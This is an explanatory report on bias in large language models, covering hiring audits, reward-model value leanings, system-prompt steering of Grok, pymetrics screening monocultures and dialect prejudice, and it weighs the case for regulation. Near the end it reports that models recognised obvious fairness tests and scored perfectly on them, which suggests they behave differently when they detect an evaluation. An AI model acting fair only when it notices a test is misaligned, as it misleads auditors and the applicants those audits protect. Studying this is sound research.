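# Bias in large language models and the belief that AI is objective: the evidence and the case for regulation

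## What bias and objectivity mean for a language model

A large language model (LLM) is a computer system that learns from large amounts of text to produce new text. LLMs run ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and the other chatbots that more than a billion people now use, and organisations also use them in decisions about people, such as whom to interview for a job. An LLM can treat people differently by race, gender, dialect or politics, and many users may take its answers as neutral because a machine wrote them. Both problems trouble researchers and lawmakers, but whether together they justify regulation depends a good deal on what "biased" and "objective" mean. Each word has several meanings, and a model can be biased or objective in one sense but not in another.

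### An older worry

Concern about bias in technology is decades older than chatbots. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science traces it to Langdon Winner's 1978 argument that the people who develop a technology gain the most from it, while the already disadvantaged lose the most. Engineers proposed a numerical "fairness index" in 1984. The best-known framework for bias in computer systems comes from a 1996 paper by Batya Friedman and Helen Nissenbaum, which defines a biased system as one that systematically and unfairly discriminates against some people in favour of others. By this definition, a systematic error with no unfair outcome is not bias, and neither is a single unfair outcome.

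Friedman and Nissenbaum also sorted bias by its source. Preexisting bias comes from the institutions and attitudes around a system, technical bias comes from the limits and shortcuts of its design, and emergent bias appears only in use, often because the setting has changed since the system was designed. *Algorithmic bias and the Value Sensitive Design approach* (2020) brings these ideas to the debate on machine learning and adds that fixing software does not remove the social origins of the bias.

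By then, researchers had turned to systems that learn from data. Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, list the main findings of social bias, in word embeddings (numerical representations of words) in 2016 and 2017, in facial recognition in 2018, and in language models from 2020. Many of the newer studies use a less demanding definition than the one from 1996. *Position is Power* (Neumann, Zafar and colleagues, 2025), for example, counts as bias any measurable variation in output that tracks demographic information. Bias in this sense is a systematic difference in how a model treats or describes groups of people or points of view, whether or not the difference is fair. The advantage is that researchers can measure the difference before they argue about its fairness.

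### How training works, and where a difference can enter

Training begins with prediction. The developer runs text through the model, which at each step assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one):

P(next token | all earlier tokens, θ)

Here θ stands for the model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts until the predictions fit the text. Bertina and Shakeri (2026), in *Irresponsible Counselors*, an essay from an AI company, stress that the goal of this stage is to match the data, not to be truthful. Fairness isn't a goal either. Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, notes that a model that has only been through this stage tends to reproduce the patterns in its text, including biased speech. If the text calls nurses "she" far more often than "he", the model probably will too.

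The developer then tunes the model on feedback. Coyne breaks the dominant method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, into four steps. People rank possible answers by a criterion such as harmlessness. The developer combines the rankings, perhaps by majority vote, and uses them to train a reward model, a second system that scores any answer. The developer then adjusts the LLM to make high-scoring answers more likely. Some methods skip the reward model, and some use another AI model instead of human raters to judge the answers against written principles.

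Feedback may not remove the biases a model acquires from raw text. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) studied ten leading reward models, each built on either Meta's Llama or Google's Gemma. When asked "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?", one built on Gemma gave its highest scores to variants of "Love" and one built on Llama to variants of "Freedom", although the same developer had trained both on the same feedback. The split was already present in Llama and Gemma before any tuning, and it persisted when the team trained its own reward models on identical data. The effect is of medium size. Because it concerns values, it is not evidence about how a model treats women or Black applicants. But it does mean that two companies with the same raters can end up with models that have different leanings because of the text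 used in pretraining.

Bias can also enter a model through the people who rate its answers. Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs*, asked 1,095 people in the United States and Germany to rate answers to prompts about gender. Men rated the answers 18% less toxic than women did, and Black participants rated them 44% more emotionally aware than White participants did. When the team tuned separate models on the ratings of different groups, the models differed by 3.4 to 5 percentage points on toxicity or emotional awareness. Agreement within each group was also low, so the members of a group can hardly be said to share one view.

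How to treat such disagreement depends on whom the raters represent, and Coyne complains that developers rarely say. Disagreement is noise if the raters are only applying the designers' judgement to cases the designers have no time for, but if they represent the public, it is part of the result and a majority vote discards it. In the experiments by Ali and colleagues, keeping all the conflicting ratings reduced toxicity by about 53% more than majority voting did.

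Reward models can also be less accurate for some dialects. *Rejected Dialects* (Mire, Aysola and colleagues, 2025) tested 17 models on the same material in mainstream American English and in African American Language. They picked the better of two answers less often in African American Language, by four percentage points on average. One model scored a refusal higher when the question was "What is my partner's iPhone PIN?" but scored giving out a PIN higher when the question dropped the "is". However, software had produced those translations. When the team used pairs of dialect versions written by people, for which they could compare only raw scores, 11 of the 17 models scored the African American Language version higher, mostly by a little.

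After training, a developer can still influence a model's answers through a system prompt, a text that the model receives before the user's message and that takes precedence over it. Changing this prompt is quick and needs no retraining. *Users accuse Elon Musk’s Grok of a rightward tilt* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025) reports that in July 2025 Musk's company xAI instructed its chatbot Grok to "assume subjective viewpoints sourced from the media are biased". The New York Times put 41 political questions to Grok under successive versions of its instructions. By 11 July, the answers to more than half of the questions had moved to the right, while those on abortion and discrimination still leaned left, according to The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok’s answers*. A version for businesses, which ran without these instructions, gave much more neutral answers.

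The deployer, the organisation that uses the model on people, can add its own prompt. Neumann and colleagues describe a supply chain in which each party, including the end user, sees only the instructions it wrote. They tested six commercial models, placing descriptions of 50 demographic groups in either the deployer's prompt or the user's message. All six models produced more biased descriptions of people when the same information was in the deployer's prompt.

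An ordinary business prompt can introduce bias. Karvonen and Marks took models that showed almost no bias in a simple hiring exercise and added details such as a company's name and culture, or an instruction to accept only the top 10% of candidates. The models then favoured Black and female candidates, with gaps of up to 12% in interview rates. So a developer can test a model honestly, find no bias, and sell it to an employer whose prompt causes the model to discriminate.

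### Four kinds of bias

Unequal treatment of matched inputs means that a model's output changes when only a sign of group membership changes. Researchers look for it with paired tests, which change only a name or a pronoun on a CV. Knowledge at Wharton, a business school's magazine, describes such a test of 11 models, in which women and members of racial minorities got slightly higher ratings than White men with identical qualifications.

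Disparate impact is a difference in outcomes between groups, whatever the intention or cause. A screening tool that rejects everyone with a long career break has a disparate impact if more women than men have taken one.

Stereotyped associations can do harm even when a model makes no decision about anyone, for example when every surgeon in its stories is a man and every nurse is a woman. Neumann and colleagues call this representational bias. They distinguish it from allocative bias, which affects who gets what, such as a job.

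A model has a political slant when its answers systematically lean towards one political side. The shift in Grok's answers on government and the economy is an example.

A model can pass a test for one kind of bias and fail a test for another. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply for a job, and an LLM rejects anyone who has had a career break of more than a year. Twenty of the men and 40 of the women have had one, so it selects 80 men and 60 women. Swapping the name on any CV wouldn't change the decision, so the model passes the paired test. But the impact ratio, which divides one group's selection rate by that of the group selected most often, is 60/80, or 0.75.

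Suppose a second model ignores career breaks but adds a bonus for female names, and the men in the pool have slightly more experience. Seventy of each group might go through. The impact ratio would then be 1, but the paired test would reveal the bonus. Something similar happened in the study Knowledge at Wharton describes, where the impact ratio was too imprecise to support strong conclusions and the paired test found a small, persistent gap.

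Paired tests can make an erratic model look biased. Seshadri, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Small Changes, Large Consequences*, found that models which retrieve and rank CVs can react as strongly to changes unrelated to demography as to changes of race or gender. Such a model may also be biased, but a change in its ranking after a change of name does not prove it unless the researcher also checks how much the ranking moves after an irrelevant edit.

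### Five senses of "objective"

Philosophers have also struggled to define objectivity. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Objectivity* describes it as freedom from the influence of particular perspectives, value judgements, community bias or personal interests, and treats faithfulness to facts as a separate conception. In *The Irreducible Complexity of Objectivity* (2013), the philosopher Heather Douglas distinguishes eight senses of the word and argues that none reduces to another. In her account, all uses of the word convey an endorsement: "I endorse this and you should too." Calling a chatbot objective is partly a recommendation to trust it, so it matters which sense of objectivity would justify that trust.

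Five senses of "objective" matter most for LLMs. An objective answer may be accurate, consistent (the same case gets the same answer), impartial between groups, free of self-interest, or free of value judgements.

Consistency is the kind of objectivity people most easily mistake for the others. A program that deducts a mark for every missing "is" applies the same rule to every essay, but speakers of African American Language, whose grammar allows the omission, lose marks that other pupils keep. Because the rule never varies, the same group is penalised each time, whereas an inconsistent human marker might do less harm to any one group. Under Friedman and Nissenbaum's definition, bias has to be systematic, so consistency is part of bias and cannot be a defence against it.

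A model can also be accurate without being politically neutral. In *On the Relationship between Truth and Political Bias in Language Models* (2024), researchers trained reward models on datasets of true and false statements, after removing explicitly political content. The models then scored matched pairs of left-leaning and right-leaning statements, and in 11 of 12 cases they gave the left-leaning ones higher scores. This does not establish that left-leaning statements are true more often. The lean could come from the original text, as with "Love" and "Freedom", or from some feature of the datasets that the researchers missed. But the result suggests that developers cannot assume that training a model to be truthful will also make it neutral.

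A chatbot's advice seems disinterested, perhaps because a chatbot has no career to advance, but its owner has interests. WBUR (2025) reports that Grok gave misinformation and disinformation as the greatest threat to Western civilisation. Musk was displeased and promised a fix by morning, and the answer changed to low fertility rates, which is one of his own concerns.

Probably no system can be free of value judgements. *AI Narrative Breakdown. A Critical Assessment of Power and Promise* (2026) gives the example of software that predicts where crime will occur. If its designers count the value of the damage as well as the type and location of past crimes, the predicted hot spots move to business and financial districts. Data can't settle whether to count the damage, so somebody has to decide. The paper concludes that no AI system is neutral or objective. That conclusion is too strong if it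 covers all five senses, since a crime map built on a debatable choice can still be accurate and consistent about what it measures.

Douglas's "value-neutral objectivity" is a more modest standard, which means taking a balanced position across a spectrum of values, possibly leaving out the extremes. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2024) applies it to the choice of raters. A developer could get closer to this balance by recruiting more varied raters, although someone would still have to decide which positions are extreme.

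### The argument for regulation

The case for regulating LLMs because people wrongly trust their neutrality rests on four claims:

1. LLM outputs are biased.
2. People believe that they are objective.
3. The belief makes the bias more harmful, or harder to correct.
4. A rule can help.

Evidence could refute each of these claims. Large tests with realistic prompts would refute the claim that outputs are biased in a given use if they found no systematic difference between groups, or none larger than irrelevant edits to the prompt produce. Bias in an unexpected direction would not refute it. A model that favours women is still biased, even though that result refutes the charge that it discriminates against women.

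The claim that people believe AI is objective needs evidence from users. Bertina and Shakeri argue, without survey data of their own, that people experience a chatbot's advice as neutral. They cite a preregistered experiment by Howe and colleagues, whose participants found ChatGPT's replies to 50 personal dilemmas more balanced than those of newspaper columnists but still preferred to take their own problems to a human. The machine heuristic is psychologists' name for the mental shortcut of assuming that machines are more accurate and less biased than people. The claim would be false if surveys and experiments showed that most people expect AI to be slanted, or no fairer than a human. It would also be much weaker if people meant only "consistent" by "objective", since they might then be correct.

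A model can be biased, and people can believe it is objective, without the belief increasing the effect of the bias. Suppose a model rates one group of applicants four points below an equally qualified group, and a manager with no bias of her own gives the model's rating a weight *w* in the final score. The final gap is 4*w*. If she gives the model a quarter of the weight, the gap is one point. If she gives it three quarters because she believes it is impartial, the gap is three points. But if she would have given it the same weight anyway because it is fast, the belief hasn't widened the gap. To test whether the belief matters, researchers have to vary what people believe about the AI and measure whether they then follow biased advice more, or check and contest it less.

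The claim that a rule can help is wrong if the rule doesn't change behaviour. Users might read a warning and rely on the model as before, or an auditor might test the model without the deployer's prompt and miss the bias that the prompt introduces. Even a rule that worked would not prove the whole argument. A ban on discriminatory hiring software could protect applicants even if nobody believed machines were impartial, and the case for the ban would then rest on the bias alone.

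## Testing hiring decisions for unequal treatment

Hiring is a good place to test whether LLM outputs are biased, because economists had a method for detecting hiring bias long before chatbots. In an experiment published in 2004, Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan answered job advertisements in Boston and Chicago with fictitious CVs, some with distinctively Black names and others with distinctively White ones. Employers called back the applicants with White names 50% more often. Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) recount in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* that a later team sent about 83,000 applications to 108 Fortune 500 companies and found a gap of 1.6 percentage points. Researchers have since repeated the exercise with an LLM in the employer's place, but their results disagree, even about which group the LLM favours.

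### How a paired test works

A researcher who wants to know whether a model treats applicants differently by race or gender can proceed as follows:

1. Collect CVs, real or invented, and the job descriptions they answer.
2. Copy each CV and change only the name, along with any pronouns.
3. Give every copy to the model with the same instructions, and ask for a score, a yes or no, or a ranking of several candidates.
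4. Repeat this with many CVs and names, changing the order whenever the model sees several candidates at once.
5. Subtract one score from the other within each pair, average the differences and compute the uncertainty of that average.
6. Plant a bias of known size and check that the calculation recovers it.

Suppose the researcher has 400 pairs, each with a woman's name on one copy and a man's on the other, and the model scores every CV out of 100. The women's copies score 0.5 points higher on average, and the differences have a standard deviation of 4. Then:

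standard error = 4 / √400 = 0.2

95% interval = 0.5 ± 1.96 × 0.2, or about 0.11 to 0.89

The interval excludes zero, so chance alone is an unlikely explanation. With only 100 pairs, the standard error would be 0.4 and the interval would run from about −0.28 to 1.28, so the same half-point gap could plausibly be due to chance. The calculation also assumes that the differences are independent. Fifty CVs used eight times each provide less information than 400 separate ones. Gao and colleagues used each job posting four times, so they treated the posting as the unit when they computed their intervals.

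The safest way to test the effect of a name is to put every name on every CV, because differences between applications are otherwise easy to mistake for bias. Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, describe making this mistake in one of their side tests. Their schedule happened to put Black names on weaker applications, and the model appeared to mark Black candidates down by 0.32 points on a five-point scale. When they compared names on the same applications, the penalty shrank to 0.01 points.

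Checking a test against a planted bias matters most when the test finds no bias, because an insensitive test would also find none. Vohra and Ravikiran planted gaps of four sizes in a set of medical rankings. The test measured the gaps of 0.50 and 0.25 as 0.48 and 0.19. It measured the gaps of 0.10 and 0.05 as 0.08 and 0.03, but both intervals included zero, so on that task the test could have missed a real bias of either size.

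### Small gaps and cut-offs

If an employer interviews everyone who scores above a fixed cut-off, a gap of half a point out of 100 affects only applicants near the cut-off. The change in a group's pass rate is roughly the gap multiplied by the share of applicants per point around the cut-off. If 4% of applicants fall in each one-point band there, a gap of 0.5 moves 2% of the group across the cut-off, which is 200 interviews among 10,000 women.

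In *AI hiring tools exhibit complex gender and racial biases* (VoxDev, 2025), Jiafu An and colleagues report how five models, two from OpenAI and one each from Google, Anthropic and Meta, scored about 361,000 fictitious CVs from 0 to 100. The researchers assigned education, experience and skills at random and chose names to signal race and gender. Random assignment across so many CVs balances the qualifications between groups, so they could compare group averages without exactly matched pairs of CVs. All five models scored women higher than men, and most scored Black men lower than White men. On average, OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo scored Black women 0.38 points higher than White men, White women 0.22 higher, and Black men 0.30 lower.

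With a cut-off of 80, which about 35% of applicants pass, those gaps would raise Black women's chance of advancing by 1.7 percentage points and White women's by 1.4, and lower Black men's by 1.4. If 35% of White men pass, then 33.6% of Black men and 36.7% of Black women do, and the impact ratio for Black men is 33.6/36.7, or about 0.92. Under the four-fifths rule, US regulators treat a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign, so the rule would not flag this bias, even though it would keep 14 of every 1,000 Black male applicants out of the next round.

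A test that looked at race and gender separately could also miss most of the unequal treatment, because GPT-3.5 Turbo's bonus for Black women and penalty for Black men largely cancel out in an average over all Black applicants.

### What the audits found

A 2024 study by Kyra Wilson and Aylin Caliskan at the University of Washington did the most to popularise the idea of the racist CV screener. They tested three embedding models, which turn text into lists of numbers so that software can rank CVs by their similarity to a job description. They combined about 550 real CVs with 120 first names and compared them with about 500 job descriptions. White-associated names came out ahead in 85% of the tests and female-associated names in 11%, and Black men never came out ahead of White men. These percentages measure how often a test found a preference, not how large it was, and a tiny preference can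 appear in almost every test if the sample is large enough. The models are also well out of date, and they do not read a CV and write a verdict as a chatbot does.

In the same year, Gaebler, Goel and colleagues (2024) got nearly the opposite result in *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions*. This was an early version, with eight models, of the audit that Knowledge at Wharton describes. Its strength is that it used real applications for teaching jobs in a large Texas school district, which the team obtained through a public records request. The researchers took the 801 applications that included both a CV and a recorded video interview, and made eight versions of each, one for every combination of four racial groups and two genders. They then gave a model the job requirements, the CV and a transcript of the interview, and asked for a written summary followed by a rating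 from 1 ("definitely do not hire") to 5 ("definitely hire").

They also asked the models to name each applicant's race and gender, and in most cases the answers matched the intended group more than 90% of the time. All the models, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Mistral, rated women moderately higher than men. They generally rated Black, Hispanic and Asian applicants higher than White ones too, though Mistral's models did so less. The gaps were on the order of a tenth of a standard deviation. For GPT-3.5, the team checked whether the pattern depended on the set-up. It persisted when they reworded the prompt, explicitly told the model to follow anti-discrimination guidelines, removed the interviews, or changed the location from the racially diverse Texas district to a mostly White one in West Virginia.

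Gao and colleagues ran the test on more models and over a longer period. They matched 6,006 real job postings with invented candidates and asked 14 LLMs whether to call each candidate back, yes or no, for 24,024 pairs of a Black and a White name. Only pairs that receive different answers affect the gap in callback rates. GPT-3.5 Turbo, the one model from 2023, accepted the White candidate and rejected the Black one in 953 pairs, and did the reverse in 443. The gap is therefore (953 − 443)/24,024, or 2.12 percentage points in favour of White names, larger than in the experiment with 108 companies. The model gave both candidates the same answer in the other 94% of pairs.

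None of the 13 models from 2024 or later favoured White names to a statistically significant degree. Seven clearly favoured Black names, by up to 3.01 points for Meta's small Llama 3.1 8B. Two more favoured Black names, but their gaps were not significant after correcting for the testing of 14 models. Four showed no reliable gap. Pairs of male and female names produced a similar pattern, with the largest gap in Claude 3 Haiku, which favoured women by 5.80 points. The table lists five models for which both gaps are available. Positive numbers favour White or male names.

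| Model | Race gap (percentage points) | Gender gap (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | +2.12 | +1.92 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | −1.04 | −2.12 |
| Gemma 4 31B | −0.67 | −0.18 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | −0.37 | −0.03 (no reliable gap) |
| GPT-5.4 mini | −0.14 (no reliable gap) | +0.11 (no reliable gap) |

Two even newer audits found very little bias. *Minimal But Conditional* (2026), a July preprint, tested three current models, one of them open-weight, meaning that anyone can download it. After confirming that the models could tell strong candidates from weak ones, it tried to provoke bias by weakening the candidates, making the prompt more casual and adding the "culture fit" language that employers use. Bias by race and gender was very small and stayed small. The models did prefer candidates who looked more experienced, but most of that preference came from how the CVs were constructed.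 A modest part of it remained when the prompt was casual, and the open-weight model reacted to a few explicit signals of minority status.

Vohra and Ravikiran tested five recent models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5, on hiring, lending and medical triage. None of the 36 planned comparisons between groups was statistically significant after correction for multiple testing. In hiring, Black names scored 0.047 points higher on a five-point scale, and yes-or-no decisions differed by 0.2 percentage points. The hiring rankings were precise enough to rule out a penalty for Black candidates of more than about 0.05 places in a list of four. The lending and triage rankings were less precise and could have missed a somewhat larger penalty.

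### Why the results conflict

Even if older models favoured White men and newer ones do not, that can't account for all the disagreement among these audits, because GPT-3.5 appears in three of them and behaves differently in each. It favoured White and male names in the test by Gao and colleagues, and women and minorities in the Texas applications. In the experiment with 361,000 CVs, it favoured women and penalised Black men. OpenAI updated GPT-3.5 several times, so the three teams may not have tested quite the same system, but their designs differed far more. One team asked the model for a single word about a short profile, another for a written assessment of a full application, and the third for a number out of 100.

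The form of the question may explain some of it. Vohra and Ravikiran checked an earlier study of charitable aid, in which the same models favoured minority applicants when rating requests one at a time but penalised some of them when ranking requests side by side. Rozado (2026), in a report for the Manhattan Institute, a think tank, likewise found a disparity that was not apparent when models judged CVs one at a time. But Vohra and Ravikiran could not reproduce the reversal in hiring, lending or triage. Unlike the earlier study, theirs let models give equal ranks. A model that cannot do so must find some basis for ranking one identical candidate above another.

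Apparent demographic bias is often an effect of the order in which candidates are listed. *Gender and positional biases in LLM-based hiring decisions* gives a model a man's CV and a woman's CV for the same job, then swaps the genders so that a difference in CV quality is not mistaken for a gender preference. The order needs to be swapped too. In Vohra and Ravikiran's rankings, candidates gained 0.11 places from being listed first. That is about twice the estimate for any demographic group, although the data are too noisy to be sure which effect is bigger. An auditor who always listed the White candidate first would mistake this position effect for racial bias.

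Prompt wording seems to matter less than prompt content. Gaebler and colleagues reworded their instructions and got the same result, as did Vohra and Ravikiran. But when Karvonen and Marks added information about the employer, gaps appeared in models that had seemed fair. Instructions against bias worked in the simple version of their test but failed once those details were added. Finding and neutralising the directions in the model's internal activity that represent race and gender did work. *Minimal But Conditional* added culture-fit language to prompts for newer models and found no such gap. Perhaps the models have improved or its prompts were milder.

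Many researchers suspect that models learn the usual prejudices from their training text and that developers over-correct when tuning the models to avoid them. Gao and colleagues favour this explanation, and An and colleagues and Knowledge at Wharton also raise it. It fits the results for OpenAI's models, which favoured White names in 2023, favoured Black names in 2024 and showed no reliable gap in 2026. It also fits the finding that models that favour Black names tend to favour women. But these audits compared finished products that differ in size, training text and many other ways. A proper test would require running the same audit on one model before and after tuning.

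For anyone deciding whether to regulate, the direction of the bias matters less than how much it varies between models. A rule based on the assumption that LLMs favour White men would target the wrong problem in most models released since 2024, but regulators can't assume that LLMs are now fair either, because some aren't and employers may still be using them.

### Racial gaps without names

All these experiments used invented or altered applicants. The best evidence on real applicants comes from *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026), a Stanford-led study presented in June 2026. It covers about 4.2 million applications to 1,746 positions at 156 employers between 2018 and 2022. All the employers used the same vendor, pymetrics.

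The tools in this study were classifiers, not LLMs. Applicants played 12 or 16 short online games that measure traits such as attention and willingness to take risks. For each client, pymetrics trained a classifier to distinguish the play of at least 50 of the client's current employees from that of random people in the pymetrics database. An applicant who scored above 0.5 got a "recommend". The classifier did not use CVs, and pymetrics tried to remove bias from every model it built.

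Across all positions, the tools recommended 58.3% of White applicants and 52.5% of Black applicants, an impact ratio of 0.90, which looked acceptable. The researchers also calculated the ratio for each position separately, as US guidelines for employers intend. About 11% of positions had a ratio for Black applicants that was below 0.8 and statistically significant, and about 5% did for Asian applicants. These positions received 26% of all applications from Black people and 15% of those from Asian people. (Some summaries, including Stanford HAI's *AI Hiring Tools Can Yield Racial Bias and Systemic Rejection*, give these as shares of applicants.) If the tools had recommended every group at the rate of the most successful one, about 40,000 more applications from Black and Asian people would have gone forward.

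Pooling results across jobs can hide gaps between groups, because gaps in opposite directions can cancel out. Suppose a vendor's tools recommend 80 of 100 Black applicants and 60 of 100 White applicants for warehouse jobs, and 30 of 100 Black applicants and 50 of 100 White applicants for finance jobs. Each group gets 110 recommendations out of 200, so the ratio of the Black recommendation rate to the White rate is 1 overall, but it is 0.6 in finance.

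The study did not measure how well the applicants would have done the jobs, so it cannot establish that the gaps were unjustified or illegal. The cause is also unknown, as Dan Jurafsky, one of the researchers, says in Stanford University's *AI hiring tools show racial bias* (2026). Only about 40% of applicants stated their race, and the researchers think the true extent of the gaps is greater than they could count. The study does show that a tool can produce large racial differences without seeing a name, and a paired test on names would not detect them.

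### Rejected by every employer

The Stanford team used the same data to follow people from one employer to another. A rejected applicant can normally apply elsewhere and get a fresh judgement. But if the next employer uses the same model on the same information, the applicant will get the same result.

The tools rejected about 42% of applications to the average position. If employers decided independently, an applicant to four such positions would have about a 3% chance (0.42⁴) of being rejected for all of them, and an applicant to ten would have about a 0.02% chance. If all the employers used the same model, the chance would be 42% however many applications the person sent. The observed rates lie in between. Among people who applied to four positions, 10% got no recommendations, as did 4% of those who applied to ten.

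Rejection rates vary between positions, so the team built a more careful baseline from each position's own rate. Complete rejection was more common than this baseline predicted at every number of applications. The baseline was accurate, however, when the team repeated the calculation for the 83,000 applications that economists had sent to large US companies, which used no common screening system.

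Most of this repetition came from models that were similar rather than identical. Different companies shared 42 of the models, but few applicants were assessed by the same one twice. An applicant's game results stayed on file for 330 days, and models that gave those results roughly the same weight tended to make the same recommendation. When the researchers ran 939 applicants through 495 models, at least 52 models recommended each applicant. But to bring the risk of complete rejection below 0.1%, people would have had to apply to 25 positions similar to those they had chosen, compared with 10 if the decisions had been independent.

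*Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (2026) questions how much harm this does. With a fixed number of jobs and candidates, the same number of people end up without work whether or not employers share an algorithm. And if companies hire in turn from a common ranking, each hire removes a competitor, so a candidate one company passes over may be the best one left for the next. The second argument applies poorly to pymetrics, whose tools compared each applicant with a fixed threshold, so someone who scores 0.45 does not move up when a rival takes a job. The first argument is stronger, so the objection to a shared screener has to concern who stays unemployed and for how long. That objection is most serious where a shared model rejects members of one racial group more often, since they then face the same disadvantage at every employer.

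The pymetrics figures may not carry over to LLMs, but the mechanism behind them might. Two employers who send the same CV to the same LLM with the same instructions will probably get the same answer, and Bommasani and colleagues note that even models from different companies can reject the same people if they share training data or an underlying model. But employers write their own prompts, and the experiments by Karvonen and Marks suggest that prompts can change which candidates are selected.

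### Stereotypes about invented groups

A paired test checks for biases that a model has before it evaluates any applicants. Wu, Liu and colleagues at Princeton and the University of Chicago (2025) showed in *Large Language Models Develop Novel Social Biases Through Adaptive Exploration* that a model can also develop new biases while making hiring decisions.

They used a hiring game that psychologists had designed for people. The model plays a consultant in the fictional Toma City, whose residents descend from four villages, Tufa, Aima, Reku and Weki. In each of 40 rounds, one applicant from each village applies for a job, which can be anything from lawyer to dishwasher. The model picks one, is told whether the hire succeeded, and earns a point if it did. In the main version, every applicant has a 90% chance of success in every job. The villages do not exist, so the training text cannot contain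 a stereotype about them.

Models nonetheless sorted the villages into different kinds of work, and did so more sharply than human players had, because they explored too little. If a model hires a Tufa as a doctor and the hire succeeds, choosing another Tufa for the next medical job is sensible, since it will probably earn another point. But the model then never learns that an Aima would have done just as well. The jobs fall into four types, so each type comes up about ten times in a game. A player who stays with a successful village until it fails has a 39% chance (0.9⁹) of making nine more hires without a failure. Conversely, a village whose first candidate fails may not get another chance.

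More capable models did worse. *AI Tends to Develop New Stereotypes to Base Hiring Decisions On* (Yildirim, 2026) reports that OpenAI's reasoning model o3 separated the groups most severely. Within a family of models, the newer and larger ones were generally more biased, though newer models score better on standard bias tests, which present one question at a time. Wu and colleagues think that better models draw firmer conclusions from past results, which helps in most tasks but misleads them here.

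The team measured the sorting with an index that rises as each group becomes confined to its own jobs. When it cut the chance of success to 10%, early choices usually failed and the models had to try others. Llama 4 Maverick still scored 1.23 when it answered at once, but only 0.31 when it reasoned first. GPT-4o, answering at once, was fairer than random assignment. With more realistic success rates, which ranged from 6% to 87% across jobs, GPT-4o's score rose again, to 0.82, or 0.60 with reasoning.

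Asking the models to be fair helped only a little, but rewarding them for variety worked much better. The researchers added a bonus of 1/(1 + *n*) for each hire, where *n* is the number of people from the same village already hired for that type of job. Nearly all the models except Google's Gemini then spread the jobs more evenly than chance or human players did. If groups really do differ in their preparation for a job, however, the bonus may reward worse matches.

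How far this applies to employers depends on two features of the game. First, the model was given only each candidate's village. In a related task, placing refugees in cities, most models came close to random assignment once they were also given each person's age and education. Second, the model had a record of its earlier hires. Software that assesses every CV in a fresh session has no such record from which to build a stereotype. An AI agent that runs a company's recruitment for months and learns from the results would have one, and a paired test at installation would not reveal what it learned later.

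### From a test on names to real hiring

In a well-run paired test, the two CVs are identical apart from the name, so a reliable gap between their results means that the name caused it. Employment records cannot establish this. For example, when Gaebler and colleagues counted only a rating of 5 as a pass for the 801 Texas applicants, Black applicants did better than White ones. When they counted a 4 as well, White applicants did better. Neither result could separate bias in the model from real differences between the applicants, but changing the names did.

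However, the causal claim covers only the name. Vohra and Ravikiran point out that a name gives limited information and suggests social class as well as race. A real application also contains other clues to who the applicant is, such as schools, addresses, hobbies and turns of phrase. When Gaebler and colleagues removed names and pronouns, the differences in selection between groups hardly changed, so hiding names from a model may not make its selections more equal.

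LLMs can also treat applicants unequally for reasons unrelated to their names. The University of Maryland (2026) reports an experiment with more than 2,200 CVs in which LLMs rated CVs they had written above equally good ones written by people or other models. An applicant's chances may therefore depend on which chatbot she used to polish her CV and which one the employer uses to screen it.

Laboratory conditions also differ from an employer's. Invented CVs are tidy, and those in *Measuring Gender and Racial Biases in Large Language Models* (2024), the early version of the study by An and colleagues, follow a standard format and come with only brief information about the job. A model may also respond to the artificiality of a test. Vohra and Ravikiran showed five models requests they had answered earlier and asked what the purpose had been. When the request contained four identical applications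 under different names, the models called it a test of fairness or bias 89% of the time, without any hint that it was one, and they had ranked all four candidates equal. When the applications varied in quality, as they do in real hiring, the models called it such a test 2% of the time. A perfect score on the obvious version is therefore weak evidence of how a model behaves when the request doesn't look like a test.

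Even a realistic test measures only the model's recommendation. Whether a biased score changes who gets the job depends on the cut-off, the other applicants, and whether the recruiter follows the advice. Only employers and their vendors have the records needed to find out, and they seldom release them. Bommasani told Stanford University that without a change in policy he expects little further research of this kind, because "there's just not really any way to get data".

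## Testing how models treat dialects, accents, patients and people in care

Most of the hiring tests changed only a name, a sign of race or gender that developers can easily anticipate. People also reveal their background by how they write and speak, and medical notes often state it directly. A model that treats all names alike may still respond differently to grammar, an accent or the word "homeless" in a patient's notes.

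### Why a model can pass direct questions

If a researcher asks a current chatbot whether Black people are less intelligent than White people, it will almost certainly reject the idea. This is weak evidence of how the model would treat a Black user, because developers tune their models for this sort of question. Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues (2024), in *Dialect prejudice predicts AI decisions about people's character, employability, and criminality*, argue that developers filter openly racist text out of the training data and use human feedback to discourage what remains, but do neither for prejudice that a text doesn't state openly. A model can therefore learn to describe a group favourably and still associate the way its members talk with bad traits.

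Researchers have several ways to look for this kind of bias:

| Test | What stays the same | What changes | What the researcher compares |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dialect | The meaning of a text | The dialect | Descriptions of the writer, or decisions about them |
| Accent | The words spoken | The speaker's accent | The content or quality of the replies |
| Patient | The clinical details | The description of the patient | Recommendations or summaries |
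| Reasoning effort | The words to sort | Whether the sorting rule fits a stereotype | The amount of reasoning before the answer |

The dialect, accent and patient tests are paired tests, so the same statistics apply as for CVs. But they are harder to build than tests on names, because translating a sentence into another dialect can change its meaning, and a second speaker may also talk faster or use a worse microphone.

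### The 2024 dialect study

In *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect* (Nature, August 2024), Hofmann and colleagues adapted the matched guise technique, a 1960s method in which people hear the same content in two dialects and judge the speaker's character. The researchers took 2,019 tweets in African American Language (they call it African American English) and their translations into mainstream American English. One tweet began "I be so happy when I wake up from a bad dream", and its translation used "I am" instead of "I be".

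They put each text into a prompt such as "A person who says '…' tends to be", and recorded the probability that the model gave to each adjective on a list. No prompt mentioned race. The comparison for an adjective *x* is:

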